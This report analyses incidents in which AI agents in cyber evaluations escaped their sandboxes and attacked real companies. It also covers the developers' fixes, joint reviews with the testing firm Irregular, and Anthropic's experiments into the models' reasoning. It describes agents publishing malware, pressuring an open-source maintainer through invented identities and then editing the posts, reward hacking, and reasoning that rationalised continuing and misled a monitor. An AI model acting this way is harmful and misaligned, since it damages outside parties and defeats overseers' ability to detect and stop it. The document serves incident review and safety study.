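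### What Anthropic changed

By 31 August, Anthropic had made several changes and restarted the cyber evaluations it had stopped on 23 July, both its internal tests and those run by outside partners.

Anthropic built a classifier that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into more strongly isolated environments and used unreleased models to look for ways out of them. It restarted tests run by partners only after setting out practices that it asked the partners to commit to.

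It also paused the riskier training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August, most training had resumed with a version of the classifier that Anthropic had changed to avoid encouraging models to evade it. Some high-risk environments still needed human review before resuming, and others needed an improved classifier.

Anthropic also describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This effort began in April and was not a response to the incidents. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

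Some of Anthropic's training repairs also came before the incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. It had also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. Such training could teach a model to hide the reasoning that incident reviewers depend on.

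Anthropic suspects that remaining faults in its training environments contributed to the incidents. To test whether such faults can cause this kind of behaviour, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead a model to attack outsiders. But it does not show that this happened to Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, whose training, Anthropic says, included far fewer such environments.

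### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first moved to contain the agents. On 20 July, it blocked all ExploitGym runs, cut off outside connections from the research environment and began removing Artifactory from it. In its July announcement, OpenAI accepted that stricter controls would slow its research.

Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use and shut it down. Without a complete list of where its models are running, a developer cannot be sure that it has switched them off.

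OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many staff it moved. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said it would first run smaller experiments to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. It did not publish any result the models would have to achieve before the large run could start.

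OpenAI's longer-term plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem. If responders cannot then establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

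If OpenAI had applied this rule on 19 July and people had followed it, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 (author's arithmetic). The rule might also have reversed the decision of 27 June, since the responders knew that the alert was real, but only if scanning inside the research network counted as serious enough. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels when it published the plan.

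In its plan, OpenAI repeatedly uses the heading "Changes made" for sections that include tools it "is developing" and steps it "will" take. The heading makes the repairs sound more complete than they were, though a company can reasonably publish a plan before finishing the work.

### Matching repairs to causes

Most of the repairs answer a cause that the reviews identified. Outsiders can check few of them.

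| Cause | Repair | Status at publication | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Remove Artifactory from the research environment and restrict outside connections at two levels | Artifactory removed, wider restrictions in progress | JFrog, which makes Artifactory, can confirm the flaws and the patches, but not OpenAI's network settings |
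| OpenAI: monitors did not cover these tests | Compulsory monitoring for capable models that use tools | In force | Nothing without access to OpenAI |
| OpenAI: staff did not escalate warnings | Severity levels, named teams and clear authority to stop a run | Partly in development | Nothing without access to OpenAI |
| OpenAI: training rewarded cheating | Reward models for stopping safely or reporting a broken task | In progress | Researchers can test released models on broken tasks |
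| Anthropic: the network was open | Check the environment before every test and isolate it better | In force | Partners can check the environments they run |
| Anthropic: nobody watched the runs | A classifier that can stop a run | In force | Nothing on internal tests without access to Anthropic |
| Anthropic: the prompt set no limits | State in every prompt what the model may and may not do | In force | Partners can read the prompts they use |

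Escalation is the weakest point in OpenAI's plan. Its failure contributed most to letting the incident happen, and in late August its repair was among the least complete. It is also one of the hardest parts for an outsider to verify. A tester can try to break through a network restriction, but no one can know whether a tired engineer will stop an expensive test at three in the morning until it happens. OpenAI could run drills with fake alerts and publish its staff's response times.

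Anthropic's repairs are generally easier to check because other organisations ran the tests that went wrong. A partner that has to verify its own network before each test knows whether it did so. This helps less with Anthropic's internal tests, where readers still have to rely on the company's own account.

### Restarting before outsiders had reported

Anthropic had restarted its cyber evaluations by 31 August, while METR's independent review was still being planned and Anthropic's own study of why the models had acted as they did was unfinished. In July, Anthropic had blamed mainly operational errors. By the end of August it had also named two alignment problems, and it revised its view again in September.

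Restarting the cyber tests was defensible. Anthropic had known since July that the network was open, and it could close it without understanding Claude's motives. Leaving the tests off would also have left Anthropic knowing less about what new models could do. The case for restarting most of the training was weaker, because Anthropic suspected that faults in training had contributed to the incidents and had not yet established how much.

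OpenAI waited longer to resume the most relevant work. When it published its report, only some research had slowly resumed and the largest training run was still on hold. METR and Redwood published their report the same day, and OpenAI had drawn on their work in its own analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period leaves out the warnings of May and June, the slow response on 19 July and the repairs. The public has little more than OpenAI's own account of all of these.

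### What OpenAI left unexplained

Forlini criticised OpenAI's technical report for leaving out the prompt that the agents received. OpenAI did not reply to Forlini's request for comment about the prompt. The report also contained no code and none of the messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. Hugging Face's report on the break-in, published in July, was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems.

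The missing prompt is a serious gap because Anthropic's review found that the prompt was one of the things that went wrong. Without it, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had told its agents to stay within the test. In the companion post, OpenAI quotes an agent reasoning that its instructions were about the assigned target, not Hugging Face. This suggests at least some agents understood the limits, but readers still need to see the instructions themselves.

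The technical report also contains almost none of the models' own reasoning. OpenAI partly made up for this in the companion post, which quotes more than a dozen short passages from agents' chains of thought, including some in which agents refuse to take part in the attack. The passages are informative, but OpenAI selected them, and readers cannot see what came before or after. Readers would need the longer record to work out why one agent refused while another carried on.

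OpenAI has published even less about how its staff reasoned. It does not explain why the people on call thought the test could continue on 27 June, or why it restarted its evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI says it is separately continuing to review how it responds to alignment incidents, which partly addresses this gap, but it gives no date for publishing the results.

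A blameless review could fill this gap without naming anyone. If the staff thought that scanning a network was normal behaviour in a hacking test, they needed clearer rules about what counts as abnormal. If they were reluctant to interrupt costly work, they needed explicit permission to do so. If they reported the problem to someone who did nothing, the fault lay with someone more senior. OpenAI's plan contains measures that could help in each of these cases, but until the company explains what happened, outsiders cannot tell whether it has fixed the right problem.

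## Reviewing an incident jointly with the evaluation partner

In the Anthropic cases, Anthropic wrote the prompt and had the transcripts, while Irregular designed the scenario, named the fictional target and operated the machines. A joint review of such a case has to establish what each firm believed about internet access, and which could have seen from the logs that the belief was wrong. The firms also have to decide who contacts the organisations the model broke into, who pays for the repair and who checks that it worked.

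### What each firm believed about the network

Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, but also said neither firm had known about the misconfiguration until Anthropic detected it in July. If both firms thought the network was closed, they probably misunderstood who was supposed to close it or check it. Anthropic did not clarify this in its July report.

In mid-August, Irregular wrote that its environments had unintentionally allowed internet access, and promised a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions. By November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, had told Bloomberg that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

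A written agreement on who sets and checks the network would address a misunderstanding between two firms, and an automatic check that stops a run from starting while the internet is reachable would address a missed setting. Anthropic and Irregular have between them promised something close to both, so uncertainty about the cause matters less for preventing a repeat than for deciding who was responsible.

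Both firms had records that could have exposed the fault. Irregular says it was hard to spot because hacking tests produce huge logs full of activity that looks like an attack. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This is a good explanation for missing a harmful action, but a single outside connection would have revealed the open network, so it is a poor explanation for missing that. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec: "Seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services."

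Neither firm's account covers who paid for the repairs. OpenAI, another Irregular customer, passed on Irregular's assurance that the faults were no longer active but did not mention checking this itself.

### The joint review in July

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and told Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July. It had already stopped its own cyber tests. But Irregular also ran tests for other developers, and had no reason to switch off the faulty environment for them until it heard about the fault. The published accounts don't show whether any other model used that environment over the weekend. Anthropic should still have called Irregular on Friday, even before working out the details.

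Irregular quickly disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and told OpenAI on 29 July. Anthropic published its report on 30 July and says it carried out the review in collaboration with Irregular, but Irregular had by then known about the problem for only three days. That was enough time to confirm that the network was open and close it, but hardly enough to find out why two firms had believed for months that it was closed.

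Neither firm has described how they divided the work or which records they exchanged. Irregular later recommended that companies share evidence such as transcripts under a framework agreed in advance, which suggests it had no adequate framework in July. Irregular's separate investigation was still going on in mid-August. "We continue to work with all the companies to understand what happened," its co-founder Omer Nevo said in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*.

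Anthropic contacted the affected organisations itself and gave the team that runs PyPI the technical details of the malicious package. OpenAI reported that affected third parties had been notified but did not say by whom. Deciding who will notify third parties is easier before an incident than after one, when the developer and its evaluation partner may each assume that the other has done it.

### How Irregular's account differs from Anthropic's

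Irregular describes in detail the Anthropic incident in which the fictional target shared a name with a real company. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Its engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known website. The models stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful they targeted the real site. One model also accessed a different site with a similar name and collected publicly posted credentials.

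According to Irregular, the later public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". But Anthropic had reported three incidents in three different scenarios, and the malicious PyPI package and the scan of 9,000 targets did not involve a clash of names. Irregular may have meant only that the other developers' cases repeated the first of Anthropic's three incidents, but anyone who read only its post would greatly underestimate what had gone wrong.

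Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also pointed out that Irregular gave three explanations for the name clash: its staff had overlooked the site, the site was hard to find, and new sites can appear after a test has been designed. Irregular's proposed remedy, checking names continuously, mainly addresses the third. The Record wrongly reported that Irregular had not said whether affected third parties had been notified; Irregular states in its post that they had.

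The two firms also disagree about what the incident shows about the models. Irregular argues that it shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site's security was so weak that most leading models could have broken in. That is reasonable for capabilities, since Anthropic also reports that its models used basic techniques. But it is a strange conclusion about behaviour, because by Irregular's own account most runs stayed inside the simulation, and it would be useful to know why a few did not. In September, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had recklessly attacked a system that the model believed was real.

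Irregular had been working with Anthropic for more than two weeks when it published its post. A joint review that produced one agreed list of incidents, with the scenario and cause of each, would have prevented most of this confusion.

### How the OpenAI, Meta and Google cases became known

On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face attack. The target's invented name again matched a real domain, and the model found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation for its account of the damage, which Irregular said did not extend beyond the site's own data.

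Meta followed on 5 August, saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the company's internal environment. Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays reporting by CNBC.

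Google's case came out more than six weeks later. Google confirmed to Bloomberg that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, Constantin (2026) reported on 19 September in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Irregular then said that the four developers' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

| Developer | How it learned | When the public learned (2026) | What it reported |
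|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search | 30 July; fourth incident in September | Detailed reports on the incidents and the models' behaviour |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | A short account of one compromised website |
| Meta | From Irregular | 5 August | A press statement about one compromised service |
| Google | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | By 19 September | Confirmation that Gemini had entered three companies' systems |

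Irregular's later statement makes its earlier answers look evasive. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company declined to say whether the fault had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If Irregular had told Google in late July, it already knew the answer. About a week later, it wrote that it had timed its post "to follow public comments from all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented publicly. Further down the same post, it referred only to "some of the relevant parties".

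Irregular may well have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have published the number of affected customers and incidents without naming anyone. Because it didn't, readers in August had reason to think the list of developers was complete.

### What a shared supplier changes

Constantin argues that because the four developers' incidents came from one misconfigured environment, they are evidence about managing a supplier rather than about what models can do. This is a useful correction for anyone who counted them as four independent containment failures. But the open network explains only how the models got out, not why some attacked when most, by Irregular's own figures, did not. The fault also extended beyond one round of tests in May, since Anthropic's incidents ran from January to July.

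Irregular has about 35 employees and is one of the few firms that specialise in advanced security tests for AI models, according to StartupCafe. It usually runs thousands of simulations on several models before a release and returns the results in 48 to 72 hours. When so few people do similar work for competing developers, one mistake in a template or checklist can affect all of those developers in the same week.

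When developers share an evaluation partner, one developer's review of its old runs can also help the others. Anthropic looked through its old runs and told Irregular what it found, and Irregular could then warn OpenAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI and Meta both learned from Irregular that their models had attacked someone. They might not have found out for months if Anthropic had only repaired its own tests. So a developer that finds a fault in a partner's environment should report it at once, and the partner should immediately warn every customer that used the same environment, even if it doesn't yet know of any harm.

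After the warning, each developer should also search its own records. Irregular could tell its customers only about the incidents it knew of. Anthropic's January case surfaced only after the joint review, so a developer that relied entirely on Irregular's first list would have stopped searching too soon.

Only the supplier can answer some questions about an incident. Irregular says that models from a few of its customers were involved in the name-clash incident. Models from two or more developers may therefore have broken into the company that owned the real site. Each developer would know what its own model had taken, but only Irregular could give the victim the full list.

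Irregular also has data useful for studying model behaviour. It gave models from competing developers the same task in the same environment, with the same accidental route to the internet. If it published how many runs each model had and how many of those runs attacked the real site, readers could compare the models directly. Irregular has a commercial reason to keep the numbers private, because its customers may not want that comparison published.

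### The UK AI Security Institute's review of its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately opened the network connection to let agents download tools, so it had no misunderstanding about the network to resolve. AISI also ran the test itself, which meant it could review the models from several developers together.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which models practise hacking, and ran seven models on them in 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team soon discovered that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then examined all 122 runs with automated scans and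 expert reading.

The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent; percentages are the author's arithmetic). These percentages are only a rough guide because the runs influenced one another. One agent left messages and account details on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

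In the worst case, the agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve its malicious code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI admits that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented harm.

OpenAI's account shows the value of having one reviewer for all the runs. Sol had reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. With only Sol's transcript to review, OpenAI would have struggled to explain where the token came from, and the other developer would not have known that anyone had used it.

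AISI published a 35-page technical report that lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law. It accepts blame for several. It had named some systems as off limits but had not told the agents what they could do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI also concedes that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with older models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. But it does not blame the faulty prompt for everything, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

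AISI was judging its own work, and it depends on developers to supply models with their filters off, so it had reasons to be lenient with itself and with them. But it published the number of runs, the models and the actions, which outsiders can use to question its conclusions. Woodward complained that an outside reader could not test anything in Irregular's post.

AISI said it would follow its first report with an audit of its past evaluations and an independent review by METR, whose scope the two were still discussing. AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic is better placed to study this because it can examine the model's internal workings and restart the model from points in the transcript. In September, Anthropic said it planned an alignment assessment of the AISI transcripts. This division of work is sensible, provided AISI keeps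 its own copy of the records and can publicly disagree.

### New requirements for partners

At the end of August, Anthropic said it had asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. In September, it said partners must meet these requirements before running such models. The requirements apply in full when a partner runs cyber tests with its own sandboxes, agents or testing software. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards are exempt.

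By default, the test must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The partner keeps the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox and verifies the setup before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model look for ways out, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. During this exercise, people must watch closely and the internet must be off, and ideally it all runs inside a second sandbox. The model's instructions are to stop and report if it succeeds.

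The partner also confirms that the task has a solution. Every prompt must specify the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. During the run, a monitor configured with these limits tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model crosses a limit, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The check before each evaluation would very probably have prevented the Irregular incidents but not AISI's, because AISI wanted internet access. In such cases, Anthropic will now work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. That is reasonable after what happened, but it lets a developer influence how outsiders test its product. A developer could refuse internet access for good safety reasons and also end up with a less alarming result. Evaluators should therefore publish any restriction a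 developer required and explain what they could not test because of it.

These practices also take time. Ideally, Anthropic wants partners to spend a long time on escape testing before they begin an evaluation, but Irregular typically has two or three days for the whole job. Partners will be tempted to rush the new checks unless developers give them longer deadlines.

The August list mostly covers preventing and stopping incidents. It sets no deadline for telling the developer or the partner's other customers, no period for keeping logs and no rule on who contacts victims. OpenAI's planned review of outside testing should fill some of these gaps.

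US agencies have addressed part of the gap with voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so it applies to both developers and evaluation partners. Its ten practices include collecting evidence, verifying containment before restarting agents and coordinating with affected parties. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also recommend preserving the test environment as far as an investigation requires. This matters when a supplier fixes a fault on the day it learns of it. A quick repair protects other potential victims, but the supplier should first save a copy of the faulty configuration so that investigators can later check how the fault arose. Irregular does not mention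 saving a copy in its account.

### Speed and the shared interest in a mild verdict

The best argument for joint review is speed. Within days of Anthropic's call, Irregular had disabled the faulty evaluation and warned at least one other customer. An independent investigation could not have done this in time, because Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in September and the initial term alone is eight weeks. The network had to be closed and the victims told long before then.

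A joint review may also be fairly reliable about who caused a fault, because each firm has a reason to challenge the other's version. Their interests are much closer when they judge how serious the incident was. The developer wants people to trust its model, the supplier wants people to trust its tests, and both want to keep working together. ComplexDiscovery lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients and reports that investors valued the firm at $450 million in September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both said after the incidents that they would continue to work with Irregular.

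The firms' wording somewhat supports this worry. Anthropic, which had reviewed the incidents jointly with Irregular, described a misunderstanding between the two companies, while Meta's press statement described a misconfiguration by Irregular. Both descriptions could be accurate, but Anthropic's puts much less blame on Irregular. Anthropic's first verdict on its own models was also mild. It corrected that verdict in September, though this somewhat damaged its reputation, so the findings of a joint review do not have to be final. Irregular has published no comparable revision of its claim about a single scenario.

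Firms can keep the speed of a joint review and still reach separate verdicts. They could agree on the facts, such as when the network was open, which runs used it and what the models took, and publish these together. Each would then write its own judgment of the causes and severity, and say where it disagreed with the other. An outside investigator would need both firms' records. When Anthropic announced METR's access, it mentioned its transcripts and employees. Unless Irregular also hands over its network logs and configuration files, METR will have to rely on the two firms' account of how the network came to be open.

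## Establishing why the model acted as it did

Anthropic's first explanation was that Claude attacked real companies because it mistook them for part of a simulation. If that is right, developers can concentrate on fixing their test environments, because Claude would have stopped had it known the companies were real. If Claude would have attacked anyway, it could do similar damage wherever it has a difficult task and an internet connection.

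### The July answer and the September correction

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It had sensible grounds for this, because the prompt was misleading and capture-the-flag tasks deliberately tell the model to attack. Test environments also often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the target is real.

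Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning seemed to fit this explanation. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be wrong. It then dismissed the worry, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that had certified the websites' identities, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

But the July account already showed that in all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real, and it carried on. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation could therefore explain at most two of the three incidents then known.

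In September, Anthropic blamed the incidents on two faults in the models. One was "biased reasoning", or reading evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing, and the other was "recklessness", or pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on Claude's own account, which it said it had done because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Despite this correction, The Next Web wrote in its coverage of the September assessment that the environment had accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it".

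To show bias, researchers need evidence that the model could have read the signs correctly. Showing recklessness requires evidence that it would have gone on even with serious doubts about the simulation.

### Methods for studying a model's reasons

Anthropic's main method was to read the model's chain of thought alongside its actions. The chain of thought shows only the reasons the model gave, which may be incomplete or wrong.

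Researchers can also question the model by cutting off the transcript at a chosen point, inserting a question as if a person had interrupted the test, and recording the answer. The wording matters a good deal, because a model asked "What's going on?" will often answer differently from one asked whether it is connected to the real internet.

In resampling, researchers restart the model from a point in the transcript, usually after editing the preceding text, and count how often it takes the same action. For example, they might add a sign that a server is real and compare the results with those from the unedited transcript. If the replay lasts several turns, another Claude model imperfectly simulates the responses of the outside systems. The model's earlier actions also remain in the transcript, so it may misbehave in a replay partly because it had already been misbehaving.

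Anthropic used two interpretability tools to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary English, and the template lens measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word. The autoencoder's descriptions can be false and the lens scores only single words, so Anthropic takes a finding more seriously when the two tools agree.

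Finally, researchers can build a new test that resembles the incident and run models through it from the start. This removes the influence of the old transcript, but the new test is also a simulation, which complicates the investigation if researchers are asking whether a model can tell it is in one.

Anthropic used models to classify most of the results, and people could check only some of the classifications. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict in both conditions.

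Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is strange after the mistake in July, since experience with a model's explanations does not make them true, and resampling at least measures what the model does.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's reading of the chain of thought. Repeating the resampling is harder, because the task instructions alone trigger the classifiers on Anthropic's released models. An outsider would need access to Mythos 5 without those classifiers. METR, which has agreed to investigate the same incidents, is better placed than most to repeat the resampling.

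### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 of a nearly 1,900-action run, and it settled on the PyPI plan between actions 60 and 69. At action 81, it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page suggested it was on the real internet. At action 82, it wrote that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise real systems by giving separate instances of the model each tool output from the incident without the preceding context. These instances classified 79 percent of the outputs as evidence of real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real only three times, or in about 1 percent of actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 percent of actions and did not address whether it was real in 27 percent.

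Some of this gap has innocent explanations. The researchers asked the separate instances whether each output was real, but nobody asked during the incident. Those instances had not read a prompt stating that there was no internet access. A person told this by the organisers would also start out sceptical.

But the model should have become less sceptical as it saw more evidence. Suppose the prompt leaves only a 1 percent chance that the network is real, and each new clue is twice as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. After seven independent clues, the chance rises to about 56 percent (author's arithmetic). Mythos 5 saw hundreds of outputs. They were not independent, and a very good simulation would reproduce many of them, but the model never systematically tested whether the network was real.

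Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged this possibility in as many as 88 percent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online around action 1,400, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating.

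The figure fell to nearly zero after one compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a shorter summary, and jumped back to about 40 percent after a later one. The beliefs the model stated may therefore have depended partly on how the latest summary described what had happened.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 percent when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic found a smaller difference between questions asked just after dangerous actions (13 percent) and those asked after other actions (17 percent), which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

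When Mythos 5 admitted a chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered this to 2 percent or less, though it had no new information about the target.

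These results are good evidence of biased reasoning, but they do not show that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. When two answers contradict each other, at least one is not an honest report of what the model believes, but researchers still can't tell which.

The written reasoning also misled Anthropic's offline monitor, which flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

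### Whether belief changed what Mythos 5 did

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the systems were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. In some replays, the researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as realistic certificate details. In others, they added signs of a simulation or changed nothing. They then let the model continue for five turns.

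At action 67, signs of reality made the model more likely to write that its target might be real, raising the share of replays in which it did so from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45 percent of replays, whichever signs it had seen. At action 58, that rate ranged from about 74 to 89 percent, and the signs again had no clear effect.

This is the best evidence against the July explanation because it does not depend on the model reporting its motives honestly. But a model that writes that a target might be real may still be unsure. In a further version, the researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Use of the original upload route then fell to 0 percent, although in 22 percent of replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

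Mythos 5's belief about whether it was in a simulation affected its actions, but only when the researchers left no room for doubt that the situation was real. Otherwise, the model behaved as if any chance of a simulation gave it permission to continue. That is a reckless standard for publishing malware on a public registry, even if the model sincerely thought a simulation was more likely.

At the end of the replays, Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. With both starting points combined, it said they might do so in 10 percent of unedited replays, 17 percent of those with signs of reality and 3 percent of those with signs of a simulation. The margins of error were wide, so this result adds little, but it does suggest that a model can write that its target might be real and still deny that its actions might affect anyone.

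In another experiment, the researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model never stopped in replays without the reminder, but it stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the most recent message. The rate fell to 55 percent if the model had taken one turn since the reminder, 45 percent after two turns and 40 percent after three.

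Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that a model already on a course of action interprets new evidence as support for continuing. The other two incidents it studied in depth followed the same pattern. A simpler possible explanation is that models give extra weight to the latest message, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Either way, the result suggests that relying on the opening prompt is risky. If a limit loses more than half its effect in three turns, it may have little effect after a thousand. A limit at the start could still work better than a late reminder, because it might prevent the model from adopting the plan. Repeating the limits throughout a long run would take an evaluator almost no effort.

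The interpretability results are much weaker. Where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more common than in comparable text (11.6 percent of positions against 8.2 percent). The model referred explicitly to a simulation in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19 percent) the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real. It would be useful to check how often the autoencoder produces the same signal when the environment really is simulated.

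Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, and found stable signals in 103 of them, about 4 percent. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may just have been describing the text. Anthropic rightly treats these findings as inconclusive, and its case that Mythos 5 was reckless does not depend on them.

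### The other models had different reasons

The internal research model's case comes closest to fitting the July explanation. Its target machine had been set to run for only 24 hours and shut down in the middle of the task. The model then spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet and took neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets.

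This conclusion was also biased, though less severely. A separate instance, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged that 66 percent of it pointed to the real internet, compared with the 31 percent the model had judged to do so during the incident. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation 75 percent of the time. When asked about this afterwards, it always acknowledged at least some bias, and in 28 percent of answers it concluded instead that the environment was real.

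The model's behaviour followed its belief about whether the situation was real more closely than Mythos 5's did. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped. It stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. It never stopped when the researchers made the company look fictional, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

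Anthropic could not determine whether the model's successive decisions to stop or continue were independent, so it is unclear how lucky the original stop was. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time (author's arithmetic). If the decisions were closely linked, a model that had once decided to continue might never have stopped.

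In the most useful experiment, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When restarted from the moment it found that its target was down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When restarted later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 percent of replays. The model would apparently have accepted failure if the test had allowed it to, especially early on.

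The fourth incident supports this. The early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but an error in Anthropic's test software prevented it from doing so. It tried to abort seven more times during the run. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* points out that this model never reasoned that it was in a simulation. It treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning passages, and considered that they might belong to someone unconnected in only 1 percent.

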